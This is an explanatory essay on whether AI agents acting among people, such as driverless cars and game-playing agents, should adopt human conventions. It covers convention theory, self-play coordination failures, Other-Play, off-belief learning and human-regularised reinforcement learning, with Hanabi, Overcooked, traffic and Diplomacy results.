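# Should AI agents follow human conventions or behave as recognisable machines when they act among people?

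## What does it mean for a machine to act like a person, or like a machine?

When a driverless car and a human driver reach an unsignalled junction at the same moment, one has to let the other through. Two human drivers settle this mostly without thinking, going by a rule of priority, who arrived slightly earlier, or who seems to be slowing down. The driverless car's engineers have to decide whether it should do what a local driver would do, perhaps including the small liberties that local drivers take, or behave in a fixed way of its own that people learn to recognise and count on.

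Designers of other artificial agents face the same decision. Delivery robots share pavements with pedestrians, robot arms hand parts to factory workers, and software agents built on language models negotiate, book and write on somebody's behalf. A group in which people and artificial agents meet and affect one another's results is a mixed population, and the effects run both ways. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, writes the traffic case as an equation:

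x(t+1) = f( x(t), u_A(t), u_H(t) )

Here x is the state of the road (each vehicle's position, speed and heading), u_A is the autonomous car's action and u_H is the human driver's. The next state depends on both actions. When a car starts to nudge into a lane, the drivers already there slow down. Sadigh complains that the industry mostly treats people as moving obstacles and overlooks this influence. What the human driver at the junction does therefore depends partly on what the machine does, so she has no fixed set of habits for it to copy or ignore.

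### Convention, norm and law

In much of continental Europe, a driver at a junction without signs or lights gives way to traffic from the right. This habit is a convention, a social norm and a law, so it is useful for distinguishing the three.

A convention is a regularity that each member of a group prefers to follow because the others do, where a different one would also have served. The standard analysis comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in a book of 1969 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) sets out in detail. In Lewis's final version, which allows for the odd exception, giving way to the right is a convention among drivers if:

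1. nearly all of them do it;
2. nearly all of them expect nearly all the others to do it;
3. they rank the possible combinations of actions in about the same way;
4. given that nearly everyone gives way to the right, they want any further driver to do so too;
5. they would have wanted any further driver to give way to the left, had nearly everyone done that instead.

Lewis also requires common knowledge of all this, meaning that the drivers know it, know that the others know it, and so on without end. Several philosophers think this requirement is too strong. Cristina Bicchieri, who works on social norms at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *The Rules We Live By* (2006) that an established convention needs only each person's expectation that the others will go on as before. If that is right, a machine can take part in a convention as long as it conforms and people expect it to.

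A social norm is a shared expectation about how one ought to act, kept up partly by approval and disapproval. On Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm on the condition that they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should follow it too, and may be ready to punish them if they don't. For a convention, the first belief is enough. A driver who breaks a norm wrongs somebody, whereas breaking a mere convention is only foolish.

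Giving way began as a convention and became a social norm because, as Bicchieri explains, a driver who ignores priority can injure other people, and they mind. By contrast, a trader who makes the wrong hand signal on an exchange floor loses only the trade, so few people object. Sugden (2005), in *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, argues more generally that a rule tends to gain moral force when nearly everyone follows it and each follower is better off if the people he deals with follow it too. Priority at junctions meets both conditions. The Swedish thesis *Driver Interaction* studied both the informal rules that drivers use alongside the official ones and how irritated drivers get with one another.

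Law is the easiest of the three to recognise. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) describes a legal norm as an explicit, mandatory rule set by the state, along with the penalty for breaking it. The Swedish Road Traffic Ordinance, quoted by the driving-theory site Körkortonline.se in *Driving licence exam*, requires drivers to give way to vehicles from the right unless a sign or signal indicates otherwise.

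The three do not always occur together. *Yield Decisions And Perceived Right Of Way At Junctions* (2026) discusses H2, an official British rule that gives pedestrians priority at junctions. Observations suggest that drivers either do not know about the rule or ignore it, so following it has not become a habit.

Traffic law does not always settle who goes first at a junction. In *Understanding and resolving deadlock situations*, Strelau and Deml (2026) studied a T-junction that three cars reach at the same time. The car from the left is going straight on, and the other two are turning left. Under German rules, the car from the left must give way to the car on the stem of the T, which is on its right. The car on the stem must give way to the car from the right for the same reason. The car from the right must give way to the car from the left because it is turning across that car's path, so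 none of the three has priority. An earlier observation of one intersection, which Strelau and Deml cite, found that such deadlocks made up 9% of vehicle interactions over five hours.

Strelau and Deml showed 33 people videos of this situation and asked who had the right of way. Only 6% of the answers were correct. Most people gave priority to one of the cars, often the one from the right, but they were less inclined to claim priority for a car when they sat in it themselves. The participants were mostly in their twenties and were watching a screen with nothing at stake, so the exact figure may differ on the road. But people in real traffic have less time to think, so they probably wouldn't do much better.

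An instruction to "do what people do" gives a driverless car little guidance here, since people do not agree on what the situation is. Strelau and Deml recommend that a driverless car coming from the right go first, slowing down but still rolling forward to signal that it will go, because people most often expect that car to go. Human drivers in the same position put their own chance of going first at about a third or less, so a car that followed this advice would meet human expectations by behaving differently from the typical human driver.

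### Two kinds of problem

Conventions solve coordination games, in which the parties gain by matching their choices and nobody gains by departing from the match. A simple example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. In each cell below, the first number is the driverless car's payoff and the second is the human driver's.

| | Human keeps left | Human keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Car keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
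| **Car keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The table has two good outcomes, and each is a Nash equilibrium, a combination from which neither party can gain by changing its choice alone. Nothing in the numbers favours one over the other. However well the car reasons, it cannot work out from the payoffs which side to take; it has to find out what people already do. (Machines that train only against copies of themselves can settle on either answer, and so may settle on the wrong one for the country they end up in.)

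The junction is also a coordination game, but one in which the drivers' interests partly conflict. Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, gives each of two drivers at a crossroads the choice of slowing down or keeping speed. If only one slows, both get through and that driver loses a moment. If both slow, they still have to settle who goes first. If both keep speed, they may crash. "Matching" here means choosing different actions that fit together. Each driver would rather be the one who keeps going, but both prefer either outcome in which only one slows to those in which they do the same thing. A priority rule that each expects the other to follow therefore benefits both, including the driver who has to wait.

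Now suppose it is rush hour and the road beyond the junction is full. A driver who enters anyway gains a car's length and blocks the cross traffic. Everyone gets home sooner if all hold back than if all enter, but each driver gains a little by entering, whatever the others do. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which all gain if all cooperate but each is tempted to take advantage of the others. The best-known form is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game whose only equilibrium is for both to defect, though both would do better by cooperating.

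Norms are most useful in dilemmas. Bicchieri claims that a norm changes the game for those who accept it. Without a norm, a driver most prefers to enter while the others hold back. Once there is a norm of holding back, and she believes that others follow it and expect her to do the same, she most prefers that everyone hold back. Entering alone becomes her third choice, behind everyone entering. The dilemma becomes something like a coordination game, with one good equilibrium and one bad one. The change is fragile, though. When people play a dilemma repeatedly in the laboratory, cooperation starts high and drops sharply once a few players defect.

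When a driverless car follows the local convention about which side of the road to drive on, it needs to do nothing more, because human drivers follow that convention out of self-interest. Holding back at a full junction is not enough, because it leaves a gap that a human driver still gains by taking. If anything restrains her, it is the sense that others may fairly expect better of her, and it is an open question whether she feels this towards a machine. Bicchieri remarks, in a discussion of guilt and resentment, that it is irrational to resent a computer for malfunctioning, though reasonable to resent a seller who knew of the defect. If drivers think of empty cars in that way, cutting in front of one may not feel like wronging anybody. Having the car copy what most drivers do would not help, because it would then block the junction wherever most drivers do.

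### Four separate choices

The question whether a machine should be "human-like" runs together four decisions, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different ones.

Agents can differ in **which convention they follow**. A driverless car can give way as the traffic code prescribes, as local drivers do where they depart from the code, or by some rule of its own, such as always letting the other car go first.

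Its designers separately decide **whether it reproduces human variation and error**. People tire, misjudge gaps and drive differently on a Monday morning. Participants who had to say where the other two cars in Strelau and Deml's videos were heading got at least one wrong 23% of the time. A machine that learns from recordings of human driving may pick up such lapses along with customs such as giving way to the right, but no convention requires the lapses.

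Agents also differ in **how easily others can read them**. Roboticists distinguish predictability from legibility. Predictability is how closely an agent's actions match what an observer who knows its goal expects. Legibility is how quickly and reliably an observer can infer the goal from the actions. Rolling slowly forward at the deadlocked junction is a legible way to claim the first turn. "Human-like" is not much of a guide here, since some people signal early and clearly and others never use the indicator.

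The last decision is **whether to let people know that the agent is a machine**, using something such as a lamp on the roof, a label or a spoken announcement. Researchers call this disclosure, and it need not change anything else about how the agent behaves.

Designers can combine human-like and machine-like traits. A car could merge the way local drivers do, never get tired, signal early and carry a marker lamp. It would be human-like in its conventions and machine-like in its steadiness, and the lamp would make clear that no person was driving. A customer-service program could instead copy the pauses and typing mistakes of human staff and give no hint that it is software. It could also keep the typing mistakes but say at the start that it is software.

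The four choices are more independent than their effects. A car that drives as unevenly as a person will be harder for others to read. A marker lamp may change how other drivers treat the car, so a convention that suits an unmarked car may not suit a marked one.

### The case for each side

The case for copying people starts from the fact that conventions consist of people's expectations of one another. Those expectations already exist and took a long time to form, and pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers hold them without having agreed to any experiment with driverless cars. A machine that meets them can join in on its first day. If it doesn't, every human driver has to keep two sets of expectations in mind and work out, in a second or so, which set applies. It is also far easier to change one program than the habits of millions of people. Bicchieri points out that a single deviant from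 a convention does the others almost no harm, but that enough deviants can bring the group to a tipping point at which following the convention no longer benefits those who still do. A large fleet of cars that drove by different conventions could do that to a city's customs.

The case for being distinctly machine-like starts from what people infer. A driver who sees a car behave just as a person would has reason to suppose that a person is driving it, someone who has noticed her, will understand a wave of the hand and might be in a hurry. All of that may be false, and she may risk her safety on it. Human practice is also a poor model wherever people are tired, confused or in the habit of breaking the law. Because conventions are arbitrary, people can learn new ones, provided that the machine is easy to recognise and always behaves the same way. If every car in a fleet runs the same program,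 what a driver learns from one applies to the others, which is not true of human drivers. Traffic lights are a precedent, since they coordinate drivers without behaving like one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who have refined Lewis's account treat the traffic light as a model case of convention, in which drivers fit their actions to a shared signal and often do better than they could by guessing one another's intentions.

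## Why do machines trained among themselves clash with human partners?

Programs that learn to drive by practising only with one another may settle on the opposite side of the road from the people they later share it with.

Most practice of this sort is self-play, training in which an agent's partners or opponents are copies of itself. Self-play is a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and an algorithm makes those that earned a high score more likely in future. For a two-player game it goes like this:

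1. The agent starts with a policy, a rule that gives a probability to every possible action in every situation. At first the probabilities are more or less random.
2. Two copies of the agent play the game, one in each seat.
3. The algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions that earned more, and both copies receive the change.
4. They play again with the new policy, and so on until the score stops rising.

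If the initial policy happens to steer left 51% of the time, steering left avoids slightly more collisions than steering right. The algorithm then makes the policy steer left more often, which makes steering right riskier still, and after enough rounds every copy keeps left. If the policy had started at 49%, every copy would probably have ended up on the right. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, found both outcomes in simulated traffic. Ten agents moved around a small grid, gaining 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. In 20 separate training runs, some groups came to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent moved from one kind of group to the other scored fewer points than it had in its original group.

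This problem doesn't arise in chess or Go. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that when one player's gain is the other's loss, a policy from any equilibrium guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium the program found. Human mistakes only help the program. In an example from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), a program's expected score in a competitive game is 3 points, but it gets 7 because its human opponent blunders. In a cooperative game, the program starts on a joint plan worth 8 points, but its human partner does something else and they both get 1.

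### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without talking. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers are all alike, so neither player can do better than pull one at random. They match with probability 1/10, so the expected score is 0.1.

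Now change one lever so that it pays 0.9 instead of 1. Two copies of an agent that train together will settle on one of the nine levers that still pay 1, and will earn 1 point every time. A second pair that trains separately will do the same, but chance decides which of the nine it settles on. When an agent from the first pair meets an agent from the second, they match with probability 1/9, so they can expect

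1/9 × 1 ≈ 0.11 points.

If both had pulled the odd lever, they would have earned 0.9. It pays slightly less than the others, but it is the only one that two strangers can both single out. Once each expects the other to pull it, pulling anything else earns nothing. By the same arithmetic, it would still be the best choice for strangers if it paid 0.2. Self-play steers agents away from this lever because it is a worse choice for two agents that train together. Hu and colleagues ran the game from 30 random starting points. The self-play agents earned the full point in training but failed entirely with partners from other runs.

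People facing real levers would have more cues to help them choose the same one. One lever might be nearest the door or have a red handle, and each player could guess that the other would notice it too. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this by asking where to meet a friend you have lost in New York City. Hu and colleagues deliberately leave out such cues to see what agents can agree on from the structure of the game alone.

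### Defining a convention by its scores

Researchers look for these clashes with cross-play, which means testing an agent with partners trained separately from it. Here are the scores for four agents in the second lever game. A and B both learned to pull lever 3, C learned to pull lever 7, and D pulls the lever that gives a reward of 0.9.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
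| **B** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, define conventions by means of such a table. Write J(π, π′) for the average score when policies π and π′ play together. A system of conventions sorts policies into classes such that

- within a class, J(π, π′) ≥ min( J(π, π), J(π′, π′) ) − ε
- between classes, J(π, π′) ≤ min( J(π, π), J(π′, π′) ) − δ

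where δ is larger than ε, and ε is zero or a small positive number. Two policies in the same class do almost as well together as the weaker of them does with its own copy. Two policies from different classes do worse than that by at least δ. Comparing with the weaker of the two keeps plain lack of skill from counting as a clash. In the table, the classes are {A, B}, {C} and {D}, with ε = 0 and δ = 0.9.

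Lewis's conditions concern what people expect and prefer, whereas this definition needs only scores. That makes it easy to apply to programs, but it doesn't show what the convention is. It also doesn't allow for an agent that can follow several conventions. In a later version of the paper, Sriraman and colleagues let the classes overlap, so that a speaker of both English and French belongs to two.

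### Kitchens and fireworks

The problem is older than these methods. In 2010 Peter Stone and three colleagues described the challenge of ad hoc teamwork, or cooperating with unfamiliar partners without prior agreement. A typical case is a robot joining an existing football team. Hu and colleagues work on a narrower version, zero-shot coordination, in which the partner was also produced by a method designed for playing with strangers, and the agent has no time to learn about its partner during play. In 2019 two games became the standard test beds.

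Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. The team scores up to 25 points by laying out cards in five colours, each from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a token to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. The game ends after three failed plays. Bard and colleagues calculate that a game allows at most 29 hints, too few to tell players the colour and number of every card they need to play. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content, usually by asking why their partner gave it.

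Agents trained by self-play also develop their own codes. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents to play the card game Hanabi using SAD, then a leading method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but 2.52 when paired with one another. In one pairing, an agent named a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner read it as "play your second card".

The other test bed is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as they can. Carroll and colleagues paired 60 people with three kinds of agent. The self-play agents had rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while the human filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would only go round in one direction and kept bumping into the human until the human gave way. Another agent had trained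 with a model of human play, built by behavioural cloning (training a program to reproduce the actions recorded in human data). It did better than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

The gap was smaller with people than it had been in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. One self-play agent always carried soup out of a small kitchen by the same route, even when someone was standing in it, so people learned to keep out of the way. Humans can therefore learn a machine's odd conventions, at least in a game played for several minutes with one partner, but a driver who meets a car that behaves oddly at a junction has only a few seconds to adapt.

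This experiment did not show whether the better agent had benefited from human data or merely from a less uniform partner. Strouse, McKee and colleagues tested the second possibility in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), using a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that they would settle on different conventions, and kept three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. Then they trained a new agent to do well with all of them. Including the untrained and half-trained partners more than doubled the number of soups the new agent delivered per game with a model of a human player, from 4.7 to 10.6.

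In a study with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent also scored higher than an agent trained with a clone of human players. That clone was trained on half the data from five games per kitchen, whereas Carroll and colleagues used half the data from about 16, so the comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. Still, varied training partners alone can evidently teach an agent much of what it needs to play well with people in a game where both players see everything and have little need to signal.

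### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

Hanabi is harder, because the players depend on signals. One remedy is to stop agents from forming arbitrary codes in the first place. Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed along with the lever game, changes one thing in self-play. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ,

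where each φ is a relabelling that leaves the game as it was, such as swapping two levers with the same payoff. An agent that pulls lever 3 now finds its partner pulling any of the nine equal levers, and averages 0.11. No relabelling moves the odd lever, so training leads there.

In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them during training, a method called Other-Play. The average score between separately trained agents rose from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 with an additional training task. Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. That self-play agent scored 20.99 with agents from other runs of the same program, so playing well with other machines does not guarantee playing well with people.

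Other-Play removes only those conventions that rest on a symmetry of the game. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a convention it can leave in place. Two players choose between two equal levers twice, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. If they match in the first round, they can guarantee another match by both repeating their choice or both switching. Other-Play rates the two plans as equally good. If one agent has learned to repeat after a match and the other to switch, they will choose different levers in the second round.

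*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) goes further and removes the codes themselves. In its example, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob guesses which it is, for a gain or loss of 10 points. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal. Self-play agents learn to use the lamp. In half the runs "on" comes to mean cat and in the other half dog, so agents from different runs gain 10 points about half the time and lose 10 the rest, for an average of roughly zero. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and score 5 every time.

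An off-belief agent interprets every earlier move as if its partner had made it at random, but plans on the assumption that both of them will play well from now on. It learns nothing from a partner switching on a lamp, because it treats that choice as random, but if the partner opens a view of a dog, it still learns that the dog is there. Hu and colleagues prove that this procedure has a single solution, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy.

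Researchers can repeat the procedure. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them, a level-3 agent as if a level-2 agent had, and so on. Conventions come back this way, but in the same order in every training run. The table gives average Hanabi scores, with a clone of human players in the last column.

| Training method | With its training partner | With agents from other runs | With a clone of human players |
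|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Other-Play probably scores low with the clone because its agents agree among themselves on a convention that people don't use. They reliably settle on numbers, rather than colours, to mark a card as playable.

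Neither Other-Play nor off-belief learning can determine which side of the road a car should use. Left and right are equally good, and there is no third option like the odd lever, so Other-Play can do no better than choosing at random. Off-belief learning depends on players taking turns, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may settle on either option in a game with the same payoffs as the road where both players choose at once.

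### Learning the convention that people already use

The other remedy is to look at what the existing group does. Lerer and Peysakhovich keep self-play but add a second term to what the agent maximises:

score in the game + λ × log-probability of the observed actions

The observed actions are a small sample from the group that the agent will join, and λ sets how much weight they get. In the traffic game, 20 observations were enough, two for each of the ten agents. An agent that learned from those observations alone, without self-play, drove badly. Self-play teaches the agent to drive, so the observations only have to push it towards one of two conventions.

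The method also worked in games with many more possible conventions. In a second game, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to head for. This allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different codes, and a fairly small sample was again enough. In a third game, two agents could each gather plants for 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt, because hunting earns no points unless the partner hunts too. Agents that had seen examples of the existing convention, hunting, often learned it and so did better than agents trained by self-play alone.

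All the groups in these experiments consisted of programs, and each had already settled on one stable convention, which people may not have done. The drivers whom Strelau and Deml questioned about a three-way deadlock disagreed about who had priority, so a sample of their behaviour would not have given a car a single convention to learn. Sriraman and colleagues address part of this problem by training an agent with some partners that know only one convention and others that can switch between several. The agent learns to try a convention, see whether its partner goes along, and then either lead or give way. It did better than earlier methods, again with programs as partners, but in simple matching games, where a failed attempt does less harm than it could at a junction.

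### What a partner without conventions misses

People already have conventions and will keep using them. An agent that does not rely on these conventions can't misread them, but it can miss what people mean by them. For example, a human driver who rolls forward at a junction is signalling to others, and a car that registers only her position and speed will not pick up the signal.

The largest test of how much this matters comes from Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They collected 101,096 two-player Hanabi games from an online site and built stand-ins for human players from them, by behavioural cloning followed by human-regularised training (reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from a model of human behaviour). Other researchers may train agents on a released sample of 1,858 two-player games, and each agent then plays 1,000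 games with the stand-ins. These were the first two-player averages:

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 |
| Trained with a clone built from the small sample | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1, not told | 5.43 |
| Clone built from the small sample | 2.12 |

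(DeepSeek-R1 is a language model from early 2025 that played only 100 games with no special training, so its scores say little about current models.)

The winner used no human data, but there are two reasons to doubt that this shows the first remedy is better. First, the winning agent was at level 4, so it used conventions it had derived by reasoning about what a sensible partner would do. The strictly literal level-1 agent had done clearly worse with the human clone in 2021. Second, when Dizdarević and colleagues trained an agent with a clone built from the whole collection, the agent scored 22.59, close to the 22.76 that the stand-ins scored with each other. Knowing the human conventions well added about a point and a half over reasoning from scratch. A small sample was not enough to learn them, probably because Hanabi players have a great many conventions, while drivers choosing a side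 of the road have only two options.

No people took part in that test, and the data came from players who follow a written system that their community teaches. Casual players may have fewer conventions that a machine could fail to follow.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, looked for the missing conventions directly. For each card played, the researchers calculate the chance that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The "convention gap" is the average predicted failure rate minus the actual rate. If players use only this information, the gap should be near zero. A large gap suggests that they know something more, although a partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards would also produce one.

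The gap was 1.57 percentage points for level-1 off-belief agents, 21.68 for level-5 agents, and 26.16 for people in 425 games from the same site. Level-5 agents and people were almost identical in the most common situation, playing a card immediately after a partner names its colour. The literal risk of that play was 41.1% for level-5 agents, but they failed only 0.8% of the time. Both they and the human players treat a colour hint as a signal to play the card, and the agents learned this convention without seeing any human games.

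Much of the remaining difference lay in hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. Bard and colleagues describe the best-known example, which players call the finesse. Ann tells Carl that one of his cards is a 2. Ben, who plays before Carl, can see that it is the red 2 and that nobody has played the red 1 yet, so Carl is about to make a mistake. Ben concludes that Ann must be counting on him to have the red 1, and he plays his newest card even though he has had no hint about it. In the two-player games that Fukushima and Puphal studied, a hint about one card can likewise be a signal to play another. When people played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint to a different card, the literal risk of failure was 69.6%, but they failed 5.7% of the time. Level-5 agents hardly ever made such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express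 them, since it interprets each hint as the product of a fixed earlier policy, under which a hint about one card had no bearing on the next.

The level-5 agents play well with their own kind, averaging 24.16 points, but they averaged 18.52 with human partners. They lack part of the language that a human partner would use with them.

To test the effect of losing a convention, Fukushima and Puphal barred the agents from making certain kinds of play. Barring any one of the eight kinds that contributed most to the gap lowered the score only a little, because the agents conveyed the same information in other ways, often a turn later. Barring all eight together lowered it by 1.84 points, more than twice the sum of the separate losses (0.77). A machine may therefore get by without one of its partner's conventions, but lacking many could lower the score far more than the separate losses would suggest.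 Fukushima and Puphal could not run the same test on the indirect hints that set people apart, because the agents used those hints too rarely.

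## How can a machine learn human conventions without learning human mistakes?

A self-driving car has to learn from people which side of the road they drive on, because neither self-play nor off-belief learning can settle it. The simplest way is to copy recorded human driving, but the recordings don't mark which habits are conventions and which are mistakes.

### Why copied drivers crash

Behavioural cloning treats driving as a prediction problem. Engineers record many pairs of a situation o (the car's speed, the road ahead, the vehicles nearby) and the action a that the human driver took in it. They then adjust a policy τ so as to minimise

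− Σ log τ(a | o)

over all the recorded pairs. If the driver braked where the policy had given braking a probability of 0.9, that pair adds about 0.1 to the sum. If the policy had given braking a probability of 0.01, the pair adds 4.6. The policy never has to drive during training, which makes the method cheap. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) traces it to work from 1989 and mentions a drone that learned in this way to fly down a forest trail.

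Careful drivers stay near the middle of their lane, so the recordings hold hardly any examples of a car half a metre from the kerb and pointing towards it. When the clone drives, it makes a small steering error and ends up in such a situation with few examples to copy, so its next error is likely to be larger. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the standard term covariate shift for this mismatch between the situations in the data and those the learner meets.

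Suppose a clone errs at one step in a thousand in familiar situations, and does everything wrong after its first error. On average it will take 3.2 wrong steps in a drive of 80 steps and 12.2 in a drive of 160, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the errors. If the clone could recover from each error, the averages would be 0.08 and 0.16. According to *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), a cloned policy's error can in the worst case grow with the square of the number of steps.

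In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained a model to imitate human drivers, using 30 minutes of traffic recorded by the driverless-taxi company Waymo. The model predicted 97–99% of the recorded actions correctly. But when it drove one vehicle at a time in new scenes, each a few seconds long, while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, it hit another vehicle in 14% of cases, left the road in 19% and reached its destination in only 44%.

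Compounding errors explain only part of this. The recordings contain positions, so Cornelisse and Vinitsky had to infer the steering and acceleration that would have produced them. When they fed these inferred actions back into the simulator, rounded to the coarse steps it allowed, the simulated cars left the road 9% of the time, although the real cars had not. So some of the "human mistakes" in a dataset are measurement errors.

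A well-known remedy for compounding errors is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner drives, an expert gives the right action for each situation the learner encounters, and the learner adds those answers to its training data. The error then grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. But the expert has to supply all the answers, and the learner becomes a more reliable copy of the expert, including the expert's bad habits.

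Copying alone removes some mistakes. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a set of chess programs trained to imitate players of different strengths. The weakest versions seem to play better than the people they imitate. Different people blunder in different ways, so a program that picks the most common move avoids many of their blunders, though it would still repeat a mistake that most people make. The strongest version, however, plays clearly worse than the people it imitates, because strong players look several moves ahead and the program copies their moves without the planning.

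### A penalty for straying from people

Human-regularised training combines a clone with self-play. Engineers first train a clone on human data and freeze it. This is the human reference policy, τ. They then train a new policy, π, by self-play, and what it tries to maximise at each step is

r − λ × D(τ ‖ π)

Here r is the ordinary reward, such as a point for reaching the destination. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from those of the human reference in the same situation. The weight λ sets how much this difference counts. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method is similar, but the term it adds to the score covers only the recorded situations, whereas the KL penalty applies in every situation the learner encounters. The reward is meant to correct the reference policy where its predictions are poor.

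The divergence has one term for each possible action:

D(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a) × log( τ(a) / π(a) )

Suppose that at a certain junction human drivers give way 90% of the time and go first 10% of the time. For a machine that gives way half the time, the divergence (with natural logarithms) is

0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

Other policies at the same junction give these values:

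| How often the machine gives way | Divergence from people |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 10% | 1.76 |
| 1% | 3.82 |

The penalty is zero if the machine matches people exactly, small if it gives way a little more often than they do, and large if it mostly does the opposite.

With λ at zero the penalty disappears, and what remains is ordinary self-play. With λ very large the reward hardly matters, and the policy turns into a copy of the clone. The range in between is easiest to work out if the two policies swap places, giving D(π ‖ τ), the form that Jacob and colleagues used for Diplomacy. For a single choice, the best policy is then

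π(a) proportional to τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the average reward that follows from action a. The formula scales each human probability up or down according to how well the action pays, and the scaling is stronger when λ is small.

The people in the data follow the convention of keeping right 99% of the time, and they make the mistake of braking late 10% of the time. Early in training, the other cars still pick a side of the road at random, so driving on the left scores the same as driving on the right. Braking late scores 1 point less on average than braking in good time.

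| Weight λ | Machine keeps right | Machine brakes late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no preference | never |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.0005% |
| 1 | 99% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 99% | 9.1% |
| very large | 99% | 10% |

A small weight on imitating people is enough to keep the convention while getting rid of the mistake. A car loses nothing by keeping right, so even a slight penalty for departing from human behaviour makes it do so. Once most of the copies keep right, any car that doesn't will do worse because of collisions. A car that brakes late loses a point, which easily outweighs the slight penalty for braking earlier than people do.

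This works only if the mistake lowers the reward. In a simulator where the other cars ignore indicators, failing to indicate doesn't lower the reward, so training would preserve that mistake just as it preserves keeping right.

The order of the two policies in the divergence matters too. Driving researchers have mostly used D(τ ‖ π), which becomes infinite if the machine never does something that people sometimes do. At a weight of 0.075, that order would reduce late braking in the example from 10% to about 0.7%, while the reverse order would reduce it to almost zero. Jacob and colleagues report that the order made little difference in their games.

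### From Diplomacy to the road

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders simultaneously, and a player can almost never win without help from others. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from their moves.

Jacob and colleagues tested a range of penalty weights in this game. With no penalty, their program scored well against clones of human players but predicted human moves poorly, while the pure clone did the reverse. At a weight of 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. At 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human moves more accurately than the program with no penalty.

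They applied the penalty only while the program was planning its next move. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, also built it into self-play training. They then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six humans and one program, and the humans did not know which player was the program. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two human-regularised agents came first and third, and an agent trained by self-play without human data came 32nd. The two agents averaged 27% and 26% of the available score, and the self-play agent averaged 13%. An equal share would be about 14%. The leading humans scored too close to the two agents for the tournament to show which was best, but luck is a less likely explanation for the gap between those agents and the self-play agent.

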